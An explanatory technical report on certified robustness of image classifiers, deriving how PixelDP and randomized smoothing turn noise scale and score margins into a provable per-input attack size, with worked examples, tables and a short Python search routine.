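# Certified attack size for each input: how noise scale and score margins bound the perturbation a prediction survives

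## What is a certified attack size?

A certified attack size, or certified size for short, is the largest change to an input for which some method proves that a machine-learning classifier's predicted label stays the same. If a classifier labels a photograph "stop sign" with a certified size of 0.5, no change smaller than 0.5 can alter that label, even if the attacker knows everything about the model. The size is specific to each prediction, so another photograph given to the same classifier may get 0.1 or no certified size.

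### Scores, perturbations and norms

The classifiers in this report take a list of numbers x, such as the pixel values of an image, and give each label a score between 0 and 1. The scores add up to 1, and the label with the highest score is the prediction. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) introduced PixelDP, the first method to give the kind of certified size this report covers. In their talk on PixelDP, Lecuyer and colleagues used a toy classifier whose four labels are three kinds of ticket and "no ticket". On one input its scores are 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.6, so it predicts "no ticket". After a small change to the input, the scores become 0.1, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1, and it predicts the second kind of ticket.

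An adversarial perturbation is a change that an attacker chooses to get a different label. On images it can be too faint for a person to notice. The same talk shows a photograph of a giant panda that Inception-v3, a large image classifier, labels a teddy bear after a change of size 0.52 and a teapot after one of size 1.06. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency, lists evasion, the family that includes these attacks, among the most widely studied and effective attacks on machine learning.

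Proving anything about every small change requires a definition of "small". Size is usually measured by a norm of α, the list of differences between the attacked input and the original. For any p ≥ 1, the p-norm is (Σ|αᵢ|^p)^(1/p). The literature mostly uses p = 1, p = 2 and the limit p = ∞, along with the number of changed entries, which is called the 0-norm although it is not strictly a norm. In this report, attack size means the norm of the change, whichever norm is being used.

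Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, give a sense of scale for the Euclidean case. With pixel values rescaled from the range 0–255 to the range 0–1, an attacker who may make a change of size 1.0 can spend all of it on a single pixel and move that pixel through the full 255 steps. Spread evenly, the same size allows about 80 steps on each of ten pixels, 25 on each of a hundred, or 8 on each of a thousand. The two extremes come out very differently in the other norms:

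| Norm | What it measures | One pixel changed by 255 | 1,000 pixels changed by 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0-norm | number of changed entries | 1 | 1,000 |
| 1-norm | sum of the absolute changes | 1 | 31.4 |
| 2-norm | Euclidean length | 1 | 0.99 |
| ∞-norm | largest single change | 1 | 0.031 |

An attack size means little unless its norm is given. A sticker on a road sign is small in the 0-norm because it alters few pixels, though it may alter them completely. A change in lighting is small in the ∞-norm because it alters every pixel only a little. Some attacks fit no norm well. Lecuyer and colleagues leave those out, and a certified size offers no protection against them.

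### The true robust distance and its bounds

A classifier is robust at x to attacks of size L if it returns the same label for x + α as for x, for every α of size L or less. This means the top label at x must keep a strictly higher score than every other label for all such α. A classifier can meet this definition even at an input it mislabels.

The true robust distance of an input is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes its label. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) call this the minimum adversarial distortion in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. For neural networks, finding it is a non-convex optimisation problem that is intractable in general. Exact methods exist, but when Cohen and colleagues surveyed them in 2019, none had scaled beyond networks of about 100,000 activations, a moderate size for an image classifier.

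Usually one can only bound the true robust distance, from above or below. A successful attack gives an upper bound. The panda that became a teddy bear at 0.52 has a robust distance of at most 0.52, and a better attack might succeed at 0.1. A certified size is a proven lower bound. *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (Singla and Feizi, 2020) defines a robustness certificate this way, as the distance to the decision boundary or a lower bound on it. If the true distance is 0.5, a certified size of 0.1 is valid but loose, and a certified size of 0.6 is false.

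A failed attack gives neither bound. If a strong attack at size 0.5 finds no perturbation that changes the prediction, one may still exist that the attack missed with those settings. Researchers have repeatedly proposed defences that withstood existing attacks and then fell to better ones. Lecuyer and colleagues cite defensive distillation, a training technique that its inventors offered as a robust defence and that later work broke. A certified size does not depend on the attack, so a better attack cannot overturn it.

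Some numbers look like certified sizes but are not. Weng and colleagues proposed a score called CLEVER, which samples the slope of a network at random points near the input and extrapolates to the steepest slope in the neighbourhood. This gives an estimate of a lower bound on the true distance without running any attack, but the estimate can exceed the true distance.

### The linear classifier

One kind of classifier gives up its true robust distance without any search. A two-class linear classifier computes w·x + b, where w is a list of weights and b a constant, and returns one label if the result is positive and the other if it is negative. The boundary between the labels is the flat surface where w·x + b = 0. The Euclidean distance from x to that surface is

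|w·x + b| / ‖w‖.

The numerator is the margin, which is how far the score has to fall before the label flips. The denominator is the slope, ‖w‖. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ, which is at most ‖w‖ times the length of δ, with equality exactly when δ points along w. The margin divided by the slope is therefore the shortest distance at which the label can flip, and an attacker can flip it at that distance by moving straight towards the boundary.

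If w = (3, 4), b = −5 and the input is x = (3, 4), the score is 9 + 16 − 5 = 20. The length of w is 5, so the distance to the boundary is 20/5 = 4. Moving the input by 4 against w brings it to (0.6, 0.8), where the score is zero. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) showed in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* that the same reasoning works in other norms if the slope is measured differently. For attacks measured in the p-norm, the slope is the q-norm of w, with 1/p + 1/q = 1. In this example, the distance is 20/4 = 5 in the 1-norm and 20/7, or about 2.86, in the ∞-norm.

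A neural network's slope varies across the input space, so Hein and Andriushchenko fix a ball of radius R around the input and take the steepest slope of the score difference anywhere inside it. The label cannot change within a distance of the margin divided by that slope, or within R if R is smaller. Using the steepest slope over the entire input space would be simpler but would certify smaller distances than necessary. A good classifier is nearly flat across large regions and changes sharply between them, and those sharp changes would determine the bound even for inputs in the flat regions. In their experiments, the local slope bounds were up to eight times smaller than the global ones.

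The steepest slope is hard to compute. Hein and Andriushchenko worked it out for kernel methods and for networks with one hidden layer, and noted that the amount of computation grows quickly as layers are added. Cohen and colleagues call the computation intractable for general neural networks.

### The smoothed classifier

Smoothing avoids the problem by certifying a different classifier. It starts from an ordinary model, the base classifier, which can be any network. Given an input x, it adds fresh random noise to each of many copies of x, runs the base classifier on every copy, and averages the results for each label. These averages are the smoothed scores, and the smoothed classifier returns the label with the highest one. The certified size applies to the smoothed classifier and gives no guarantee for the base classifier on its own.

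The noise is usually Gaussian, drawn independently for each entry of the input. Its standard deviation, σ, is the noise scale and is the same for every input. PixelDP can also add the noise after the network's first layer, or inside a separate network placed before the main one. The base classifier has to classify noisy images well, and a model trained only on clean images may not, so both Lecuyer and colleagues and Cohen and colleagues train it with noise. When Lecuyer and colleagues trained without noise, they could certify almost nothing.

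Averaging helps largely regardless of what the base classifier is like. The noisy copies of x form a cloud centred on x, and if an attacker shifts x by δ, the whole cloud shifts by δ. When δ is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds largely overlap, so the base classifier receives nearly the same mix of inputs as before and no label's average can move far, even if the classifier's boundaries are jagged. The smoothed scores therefore have a limited rate of change, which the bare network lacked, so we can again use margin and slope to bound the perturbation a prediction survives.

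The noise is far larger than the perturbations it guards against. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 entries, and Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 on each entry has a typical Euclidean length of about 194, while the certified sizes are around 1. The noise can do little damage despite its length because its direction is random, whereas an attacker chooses the direction of a perturbation to change the prediction.

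Cohen and colleagues prove that when the base classifier is linear and has two classes, the smoothed classifier returns the same label as the base classifier everywhere, and their formula certifies the exact distance to the boundary. In the example above, where the distance is 4, Gaussian noise with σ = 4 leaves about 84% of the noisy copies on the original side, and σ = 2 leaves about 98%. The formula combines each percentage with its noise scale and gives a distance of 4 in both cases.

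### Averaged scores and vote shares

"Averaging the results" can mean two things. In its main experiments, PixelDP averages the scores. If the base classifier gives a label 0.6 on one noisy copy and 0.4 on another, the label's smoothed score is 0.5. Cohen and colleagues instead count votes, and each noisy copy contributes only its top label. A label's smoothed score is then the probability that it comes first on a noisy copy, estimated by the share of copies on which it does. Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, also use vote shares, and point out that these are not the probabilities from a network's output layer.

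Vote shares and average scores can give different winners. Suppose three noisy runs give label A scores of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, and label B the remainder each time. A wins two of the three votes, but B has the higher average, 0.57 against 0.43. More often, both methods give the same winner but by different margins. If a base classifier gives A 0.6 and B 0.4 on every noisy copy, the average scores are 0.6 and 0.4, while the vote shares are 1 and 0.

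That difference affects the certified size, which grows with the score margin. This report writes p_A for the smoothed score of the top label and p_B for that of the runner-up, and the score margin is how far p_A exceeds p_B. PixelDP's mathematics allows any score between 0 and 1, including votes, which Lecuyer and colleagues tried in an appendix. With votes, more of the predictions on the test images were both correct and certified. They explain that votes push the smoothed scores further apart and that the error from using a finite number of noisy runs is easier to estimate precisely for votes. However, the voting version was slightly less accurate against actual attacks, so a larger certified size does not necessarily mean a more robust classifier.

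### From PixelDP to the exact formula

Hein and Andriushchenko presented their 2017 bounds as the first formal guarantees specific to each input. Other researchers had meanwhile tried adding noise at prediction time as a defence, without proving that it worked. Lecuyer and colleagues combined the two approaches in PixelDP. They noticed that differential privacy, which was designed to stop a computation's output from revealing any one record in a database, limits how much a randomised output can change when its input changes a little. By treating pixels as records, they proved robustness and derived a maximum attack size for each input, which they called L_max. PixelDP was the first certified defence to work on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, where one of its networks was both correct and certified on 59% of test images for Euclidean attacks smaller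 than 0.09.

Within the year, Li and colleagues replaced the privacy inequalities with Rényi divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and obtained larger sizes from the same noise and scores. Their algorithm takes an image, a noise scale and a number of runs, and returns a label and a "tolerable size of the attack". They first circulated the paper as *Second-Order Adversarial Attack and Certifiable Robustness*, then published it at NeurIPS in 2019 under its present title.

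Cohen and colleagues then found a formula, for Gaussian noise and Euclidean attacks, that gives the largest size anyone can certify from p_A, p_B and σ alone. They dropped the privacy argument, called the method "randomized smoothing" instead of PixelDP, and called the certified size a radius, R. On ImageNet they reached 49% at size 0.5. Their base network was different from PixelDP's, so the formula alone doesn't explain the jump from 0.09. But when they applied all three formulas to a single smoothed ImageNet classifier, theirs certified sizes much larger than PixelDP's and moderately larger than those of Li and colleagues.

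## How do the noise scale and score margins yield the largest certified size?

PixelDP's privacy guarantee gives an inequality relating the attack size, the noise scale and the two highest scores. The certified size is the largest attack size that satisfies this inequality.

### Pixels in place of database rows

Differential privacy is a property of randomised computations on databases. For example, a hospital might keep a database with one row per patient and publish the number of smokers. Changing one row changes the count by at most 1. If the hospital adds enough random noise to the count, the published figure is almost as likely with one version of the row as with the other, so nobody can work out from it whether a particular patient smokes.

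The definition has two parameters, ε and δ. A randomised computation A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two databases d and d′ that differ in one row and any set S of possible outputs,

P(A(d) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(A(d′) ∈ S) + δ.

Small values of ε and δ mean strong protection. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, an outcome that has a probability of 20% on one database has a probability of at most about 27% on the other, because e^0.1 is about 1.105 and 1.105 × 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.271. This δ is a privacy parameter, unrelated to the perturbation δ in the linear example. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, by Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, used a stricter definition without δ, which limits the ratio of the two probabilities for every output.

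Lecuyer and colleagues keep the inequality but treat the input x as the database and its features, such as pixels, as the rows. They replace the pair of databases that differ in one row with x and an attacked input x′ whose distance from x, in a chosen norm, is at most L. The computation A runs the base classifier once on a noisy copy of the input and outputs a list of scores.

PixelDP's differential privacy guarantee applies to the features of the input that the model is classifying. Machine-learning researchers more often use differential privacy to protect the training data, so that a published model reveals little about any one training example. PixelDP's training procedure gives the training examples no such protection.

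The guarantee also holds after any further processing of A's output. If a function h takes only A's output, then h(A(x)) falls in a set S exactly when A(x) falls in the set of outputs that h maps into S, and the inequality already covers that set. A designer can therefore prove the guarantee at the point where the noise enters the network and put any layers after it, as long as no connection carries the noise-free input around the noise to a later layer.

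### How far an average score can move

The definition limits probabilities, but the smoothed classifier compares averages. Take one label, and let Y(x) be the score it gets on one noisy copy of x. Y(x) is random and lies between 0 and 1, and its average, E[Y(x)], is the label's smoothed score. The average of such a quantity can be written as an area:

E[Y(x)] = ∫₀¹ P(Y(x) > t) dt.

Suppose the score is 0.6 two-thirds of the time and 0.1 the rest, as in the three noisy runs of the earlier example. The probability that the score exceeds t is 1 when t is below 0.1, 2/3 when t is between 0.1 and 0.6, and 0 when t is above 0.6. The area under this curve is 0.1 × 1 + 0.5 × 2/3, or about 0.43, which is the average score.

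"The score exceeds t" is a set of outputs, so the privacy inequality applies to it at every t. Putting the inequality under the integral gives

E[Y(x)] ≤ ∫₀¹ (e^ε · P(Y(x′) > t) + δ) dt = e^ε · E[Y(x′)] + δ.

The δ stays the same because the integral runs over an interval of length 1. If outputs ranged from 0 to b, it would become bδ. The lemma also requires nonnegative outputs, which an earlier version of the PixelDP paper got wrong. Lecuyer and colleagues corrected the statement in an appendix, where they extend the method to models that predict a number. The error did not affect classifiers, because their scores are never negative.

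The distance from x to x′ is the same as from x′ to x, so the inequality also holds with the two exchanged. Together the two versions trap the score that a label can have after the attack. If its smoothed score at x is s, then at x′ it is

- at least (s − δ)/e^ε, and
- at most e^ε · s + δ.

If ε = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, and the top label scores 0.8 and the runner-up 0.1, then e^0.9 is about 2.46. The top label's score can fall no lower than 0.75/2.46 = 0.305, and the runner-up's can rise no higher than 0.246 + 0.05 = 0.296, so the top label stays ahead by at least 0.009.

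### When the top label must stay ahead

For the prediction to survive every allowed attack, it is enough that the lowest possible score of the top label exceeds the highest possible score of any other label:

(p_A − δ)/e^ε > e^ε · p_B + δ.

Checking the runner-up is sufficient, because a label that starts lower also has a lower upper limit. Multiplying by e^ε and moving δ to the right gives PixelDP's robustness condition,

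p_A > e^(2ε) · p_B + (1 + e^ε) · δ.

The exponent is 2ε because the attack can lower the top label's score by a factor of e^ε and raise the runner-up's by the same factor. In the example, the right-hand side is 6.05 × 0.1 + 3.46 × 0.05 = 0.778, which is below 0.8. Raising δ to 0.06 increases it to 0.813, so the condition fails. Even then, an attack may not exist, because the condition assumes that both scores reach their worst values at once, and there may be no perturbation that does this.

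A PixelDP certificate with δ = 0.05 holds for every attack within the size limit, because the condition already allows for the attacker gaining an extra 0.05 of score at each end. This δ is not a 5% chance that the certificate is wrong, although privacy researchers often describe δ as the chance that the protection breaks down. Chance matters only because a program has to estimate p_A and p_B from a finite number of noisy runs. The program therefore uses a lower confidence bound for p_A and an upper one for p_B, and the 0.8 and 0.1 in the example are such bounds.

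### Calibrating the noise

The condition contains ε and δ but not the attack size or the noise scale. The attack size and noise scale enter through the noise calibration, a formula for how much noise a given guarantee needs.

Let g(x) be whatever the network computes before it adds noise. If the noise goes straight onto the pixels, g(x) is x itself. The sensitivity Δ is the largest factor by which g can stretch a difference between two inputs:

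Δ = max ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖.

The denominator uses the norm that measures the attack. The numerator uses the 1-norm for Laplace noise and the 2-norm for Gaussian noise. An attack of size L moves g(x) by at most ΔL. When the noise is added to the pixels, Δ = 1 for 1-norm attacks with Laplace noise and for 2-norm attacks with Gaussian noise.

Laplace noise has a density proportional to e^(−|z|/b), a sharp peak at zero with tails that shrink exponentially on both sides. The scale b sets its width. Dwork and colleagues derive its guarantee from the shape of that density. Shifting the peak by a distance v changes |z| by at most v at any point, so it changes the density there by a factor of at most e^(v/b). With independent noise on every entry the factors multiply and the distances add up to the 1-norm of the shift. An attack of size L can therefore change the density of any output by a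 factor of at most e^(ΔL/b), which means that Laplace noise satisfies the definition with

ε = ΔL/b and δ = 0.

Gaussian noise has no such limit. If two Gaussian bells have the same width and different centres, the logarithm of the ratio of their densities grows steadily along the line through the centres and never levels off. Far enough out, one density is a thousand times the other. Those regions are improbable, however, and δ pays for them. The classical calibration is

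σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) · ΔL/ε, for ε up to 1.

Lecuyer and colleagues set ε = 1 and δ = 0.05 when they built their networks, which makes the square root about 2.54. They then chose an attack size to protect against, called the construction bound, and used the formula to calculate how much noise to add. With Δ = 1, a construction bound of 0.1 needs σ = 0.25, and a construction bound of 1 needs σ = 2.5.

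To certify an individual prediction, one reverses the calibration, holding the noise fixed and varying the attack size L. For Laplace noise, ε = ΔL/b, so doubling L doubles ε. (In the PixelDP paper, the text has larger attacks halving ε, but the adjacent formula gives the doubling.) A larger attack leaves less overlap between the two clouds of noisy copies, so only a looser guarantee holds. For Gaussian noise at a fixed σ, a larger L means a larger ε, a larger δ, or both. Either change raises the score that the top label needs, so the condition fails at some attack size.

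### Why Gaussian noise stops at ε = 1

Using the calibration far above its limit on ε gives false guarantees. Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, proved that, except when δ is very large, Gaussian noise is private only if σ is at least Δ/√(2ε) for an attack of size 1. In the classical formula, σ shrinks faster, like 1/ε, so the formula gives too little noise when ε is large. *Reviewing and Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (2019) generalised this result, showing that every calibration that multiplies Δ/ε by a function of δ fails once ε is large enough. It also found that earlier work had used the classical formula in that range and obtained inaccurate results.

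Nothing dramatic happens at 1 itself, which is only where the classical proof ends. Balle and Wang also derived an exact condition for Gaussian noise. Using the bell curve's cumulative distribution function Φ, and again for an attack of size 1, the noise is (ε, δ)-private if and only if

Φ(Δ/(2σ) − εσ/Δ) − e^ε · Φ(−Δ/(2σ) − εσ/Δ) ≤ δ.

By this condition, the classical formula remains valid up to an ε of about 6 when δ is 0.05. PixelDP's limit therefore reduces the size it can certify when the scores are good, but allows a calibration with a simple proof.

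### Noise after the first layer

If the network adds its noise after the first layer, the sensitivity Δ depends on that layer and may not be 1. The first layer is usually linear, meaning it multiplies the input by a matrix W, and Δ is then a norm of W. For Laplace noise and 1-norm attacks, Δ is the largest column sum of absolute values. For Gaussian noise and 2-norm attacks, it is the largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which W can multiply an input's Euclidean length.

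Suppose a layer takes two inputs and returns their sum and difference. Raising one input by 0.1 changes both outputs by 0.1, a change of 0.2 in the 1-norm and 0.141 in the 2-norm. The sensitivities are therefore 2 for Laplace noise and √2 for Gaussian noise. With the same noise and scores, the certified size would be half of its value at Δ = 1 for Laplace noise and about 71% of it for Gaussian noise. A convolution, the usual first layer of an image network, is also linear, so Lecuyer and colleagues write it as a large matrix and treat it the same way.

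A network learns more easily when the noise is small relative to its signals, so training can enlarge the first layer's weights. This raises Δ, and the noise then no longer provides the intended guarantee. Lecuyer and colleagues prevent this by holding Δ constant. For Laplace noise, they rescale the columns of W. For Gaussian noise and 2-norm attacks, they correct W after each training step to bring its largest singular value back to 1. Their network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, originally standardised each image. They removed this step because it made the sensitivity depend on the image, and the undefended network's accuracy rose as a result.

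Sensitivity is hard to bound tightly deeper in the network. The sensitivity of two functions applied in sequence is at most the product of their individual sensitivities, and each multiplication loosens the bound because the input that the first function stretches most is seldom the one that the second stretches most. Some common layers, such as batch normalisation, do not seem to allow a bound of this kind. Lecuyer and colleagues therefore recommend adding the noise early. For ImageNet, they added it after the first convolution of a small autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, and placed the autoencoder before an existing pretrained Inception-v3 model. They then had to calculate the sensitivity of only one autoencoder layer.

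### Solving for the size with Laplace noise

Lecuyer and colleagues define L_max as the largest L for which the robustness condition holds with the noise that the network actually uses. For Laplace noise, the calibration gives ε = ΔL/b and δ = 0, and the condition becomes

p_A > e^(2ΔL/b) · p_B.

Taking logarithms and solving for L gives

L_max = (b/2Δ) · ln(p_A/p_B).

Every attack smaller than L_max leaves the label unchanged. With p_A = 0.8, p_B = 0.1, b = 0.5 and noise on the pixels, the ratio of the scores is 8, so L_max is 0.25 × ln 8 = 0.52 in the 1-norm. Substituting attack sizes on either side of this value confirms it. At L = 0.5, ε is 1 and the top label needs a score of 0.739, which is below its actual score of 0.8. At L = 0.55, ε is 1.1 and the required score rises to 0.903, so the label is no longer certified. An ε above 1 is valid here because the proof for Laplace noise works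 for any ε.

The formula is margin divided by slope, as for the linear classifier, but it uses the logarithms of the scores instead of the scores themselves. For each unit of attack size, an attack can lower the logarithm of the top score by at most Δ/b and raise the logarithm of the runner-up's score by at most Δ/b. The gap between them, ln(p_A/p_B), therefore shrinks by at most 2Δ/b per unit.

The PixelDP paper gives two formulas for the Laplace noise that differ by a factor of √2. The description of the noise layer gives σ = √2 · ΔL/ε, and the definition of L_max gives σ = ΔL/ε. Both are correct, because σ is the standard deviation in the first formula and must be the scale b in the second. A Laplace distribution with scale b has a standard deviation of √2 · b. Dwork and colleagues also used the terms loosely, calling the scale of the Laplace distribution its standard deviation.

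Confusing the scale of Laplace noise with its standard deviation leads to false certificates. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 has a scale of only 0.354, and in the running example it certifies 0.37. Putting the standard deviation into the formula for L_max gives 0.52, which is 41% more than the proof supports. The Python library aijack, which implements PixelDP, correctly computes ΔL/ε from the construction values and passes the result to its Laplace generator as the scale.

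### Solving for the size with Gaussian noise

With Gaussian noise there are two unknowns, since many pairs of ε and δ describe the same noise. Solving the calibration for L gives

L = σε / (Δ · √(2 ln(1.25/δ))).

L grows with ε and with δ, so both should be as large as the scores permit. The robustness condition is the budget. Once ε is chosen, e^(2ε) · p_B of the top label's score is spent, and δ can use up the rest:

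δ = (p_A − e^(2ε) · p_B) / (1 + e^ε).

Nothing is gained by choosing a smaller δ. Substituting this value leaves a single unknown. In an appendix that restates PixelDP's guarantee for comparison with their own, Cohen and colleagues arrive at this closed form, given here with Δ = 1:

The largest certified size, L_max, is the largest value of σε / √(2 ln(1.25(1 + e^ε) / (p_A − e^(2ε) · p_B))) over 0 < ε ≤ min(1, ½ ln(p_A/p_B)).

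They write β for ε and γ for δ. The upper end of the search range is the smaller of 1, the limit from the calibration, and ½ ln(p_A/p_B), the value at which ε alone uses up the budget.

For the scores 0.8 and 0.1, ½ ln 8 is 1.04, so the search runs all the way to 1. With σ = 0.5 it passes through these values:

| ε | Largest δ the scores allow | Certified size (2-norm) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.263 | 0.085 |
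| 0.5 | 0.199 | 0.130 |
| 0.7 | 0.131 | 0.165 |
| 0.9 | 0.056 | 0.181 |
| 1.0 | 0.016 | 0.170 |

Raising ε at first increases the certified size L, which is proportional to ε. As ε nears 1, e^(2ε) · p_B comes close to the top label's score, so δ falls sharply and L decreases. The maximum L is 0.181, at an ε of almost exactly 0.9.

Every row is a valid certificate for the same prediction, and the search picks the one with the largest certified size. A program that fixed δ in advance and maximised over ε alone would also return a valid size. In this example, that size would be almost as large with δ = 0.05, but only 0.13 with δ = 0.001.

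A few lines of Python are enough for the search:

```python
from math import exp, log, sqrt

def gaussian_size(p_a, p_b, sigma, sensitivity=1.0, steps=1000):
    best = 0.0
    for i in range(1, steps + 1):
        eps = i / steps                    # 0.001, 0.002, ..., 1
        left = p_a - exp(2 * eps) * p_b    # score left over for delta
        if left <= 0:
            break
        delta = left / (1 + exp(eps))
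        size = sigma * eps / (sensitivity * sqrt(2 * log(1.25 / delta)))
        best = max(best, size)
    return best
```

`gaussian_size(0.8, 0.1, 0.5)` returns 0.1808. A coarser grid can only make the answer smaller, because each value of ε gives a valid size by itself.

The search in aijack goes through δ instead. It tries every δ from 0.001 to 0.3 in steps of 0.001, looks for the largest ε between 0 and 1 that meets the robustness condition by repeatedly halving the interval, and keeps the largest L it finds. However, the published listing doesn't reset the ε interval when it moves on to the next δ. In the running example, the first δ is so small that the condition holds up to ε = 1, so the interval shrinks to a narrow range just below 1, and every later δ is tested only within that range. The program therefore never reaches ε = 0.9, and by the logic of the listing it returns about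 0.169 instead of 0.181. That size is still valid, but 6% smaller than it could be. Resetting both ends of the interval inside the loop fixes this.

The calibration loses far more. At the best point of the search, PixelDP sets aside δ = 0.056 for the regions where the density ratio is too large. By Balle and Wang's exact condition, noise with σ = 0.5 needs a δ of only about 0.0012 for an attack of that size and the same ε. The score that PixelDP gives up through δ is therefore nearly fifty times as large as necessary. Later formulas recover this loss. *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing*, by Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues, shows that a sharper form of differential privacy also leads to the exact Gaussian formula.

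### Changing the noise scale and the scores

For fixed scores, the certified size is proportional to the noise scale. Halving σ to 0.25 halves the Gaussian size in the example to 0.09, and doubling σ to 1 doubles it to 0.36. The Laplace sizes for b = 0.25 and b = 1 are 0.26 and 1.04.

However, the scores change with the noise, because a base classifier is less accurate on noisier images. On CIFAR-10, Lecuyer and colleagues measured an accuracy of 95.5% without noise, 87.0% with the noise for a construction bound of 0.1, and 44.3% with ten times that noise. Suppose that doubling σ from 0.5 to 1 lowered the scores in the running example from 0.8 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.3. The Gaussian size would then fall from 0.18 to 0.11.

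The next table keeps the noise at b = 0.5 or σ = 0.5 and varies the scores.

| p_A | p_B | Laplace size (1-norm) | Gaussian size (2-norm) | Best ε for Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.17 | 0.053 | 0.31 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.118 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.181 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.72 | 0.240 | 1 (the limit) |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.15 | 0.277 | 1 (the limit) |

The two columns of sizes measure attacks in different norms, so they don't show which noise is better.

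Halving the runner-up's score from 0.2 to 0.1 increases the certified size by half, even though the top label's score hasn't changed. With Laplace noise, the scores affect the certified size only through their ratio, p_A/p_B. Scores of 0.8 and 0.1 have the same difference as 0.75 and 0.05, but the second pair certifies 0.68, against 0.52 for the first, because its ratio is 15 instead of 8. In a classifier with a thousand labels, a top label at 0.02 and a runner-up at 0.01 certify 0.17, the same as 0.6 and 0.3. Gaussian noise certifies a smaller size when the scores are low, because δ is an absolute amount of score and so is larger relative to them. The Gaussian size is 0.053 for 0.6 and 0.3, but 0.040 for 0.02 and 0.01.

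With Gaussian noise, the certified size grows more and more slowly as predictions become very confident. Once the best ε reaches its limit of 1, better scores can only increase δ, which affects the size only through the square root of a logarithm. Even with p_A = 1 and p_B = 0, PixelDP's formula gives at most 0.57σ, or 0.285 for σ = 0.5. With Laplace noise, the size has no ceiling and keeps growing as the runner-up's score approaches zero. The Gaussian ceiling comes from PixelDP's calibration and its limit on ε. The exact formula of Cohen and colleagues for Gaussian noise has no ceiling.

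## How does a certified size differ from a yes-or-no check at a fixed size?

A fixed-size check takes an attack size L and returns yes if it can prove that no attack up to that size changes the predicted label, and no otherwise. Lecuyer and colleagues describe PixelDP's certificates this way for most of their method and introduce the certified size, L_max, only near the end. The check and the certified size use the same robustness condition. The check fixes L and the corresponding ε and δ, then tests whether the scores meet the condition. Finding the certified size means holding the noise scale and scores fixed and solving for the largest L that meets it.

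### Construction bound, threshold and L_max

A PixelDP network involves three attack sizes. They are easy to confuse because the paper uses L for both the construction bound and the unknown in the definition of L_max.

| Attack size | Where it comes from | When | Same for every input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction bound | The designer chooses it to set the noise scale | Before training | Yes |
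| Threshold T | The user chooses it to decide which predictions count as robust | At prediction time | Yes |
| L_max | The program calculates it from the noise scale and the scores | At prediction time | No |

With a construction bound of 0.1, some predictions will have an L_max of 0.01 and others 0.14, so the bound doesn't guarantee that every prediction survives attacks of size 0.1. No L_max can reach 0.2, because PixelDP's Gaussian sizes are capped at 0.57σ, which is about 1.45 times the construction bound when ε = 1 and δ = 0.05.

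The largest construction bound is therefore not always the best choice for a given T. On CIFAR-10, Lecuyer and colleagues compared a network built for attacks of size 0.1 with one built for 0.3. Only when T was above 0.14 did the second network have more predictions that were both correct and certified, and that is close to 0.145, the largest size the first network can certify. Someone who needs protection up to 0.12 would do better with the network built for 0.1.

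### Two inputs on one network

Take a network built with ε = 1, δ = 0.05 and a construction bound of 0.1, with Gaussian noise on the pixels. Its noise scale is about 0.254. At L = 0.1, the robustness condition becomes

p_A > 7.389 · p_B + 0.186.

An input with scores of 0.8 and 0.1 fails the fixed-size check because its top label would need a score of 0.925. An input with scores of 0.85 and 0.05 passes because its top label needs 0.555. With the same noise and scores, the certified size is 0.092 for the first input and 0.119 for the second. The table adds two more inputs.

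| p_A | p_B | p_A needed at L = 0.1 | Check at L = 0.1 | Certified size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.40 | 3.142 | No | 0.004 |
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.925 | No | 0.092 |
| 0.56 | 0.05 | 0.555 | Yes | 0.100 |
| 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.555 | Yes | 0.119 |

The first two inputs both get a "no", although the first has almost no protection and the second misses the limit by only 8%. The third and fourth both get a "yes", but only the fourth would still pass at 0.11. The second and third get opposite answers even though their certified sizes differ by less than 0.01.

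The check is also slightly stricter than testing whether L_max is at least 0.1, because it uses only one pair of ε and δ. With scores of 0.85 and 0.09, the check fails because the condition at ε = 1 and δ = 0.05 requires the higher score to be 0.851. Another pair with the same noise, ε = 0.97 and a δ of about 0.06, certifies a size of 0.1003. If the check passes, L_max is always at least 0.1, because the search for L_max includes the check's pair.

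### One size for every threshold

A yes at 0.1 also covers every smaller attack size, but it doesn't show whether the input would pass at a larger one, and a no doesn't show whether it would pass at a smaller one. Once L_max is known, comparing it with T gives the answer for any T. The first input in the worked example has a certified size of 0.092, so it passes at T = 0.05 and T = 0.09 and fails at T = 0.1.

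In PixelDP, finding the certified size takes almost no more computation than checking one fixed size. The noisy runs depend on the input and the noise scale but not on the attack size L, so the program can reuse the same estimates of p_A and p_B for every L. The only added work is a short search over ε. A program that checks only one size can sometimes stop early and use fewer noisy runs, but its result is then less informative.

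A single size can also mislead when someone compares two models, because the model that looks better at one size can look worse at another. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues studied twelve unsmoothed networks that classify handwritten digits. They counted only the tested training images that each network classified correctly. For ∞-norm attacks of size 0.012, one network was robust on 100% of these images and another on 93%. At size 0.04, the figures were 49% and 66%.

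### Turning a check into a size

If only a yes-or-no check is available, and its answer can change only from yes to no as the attack size L grows, binary search can find the size where it changes. The search starts with one size known to pass, such as 0, and one known to fail. It tests the midpoint, keeps the half of the interval that contains the change, and repeats.

```python
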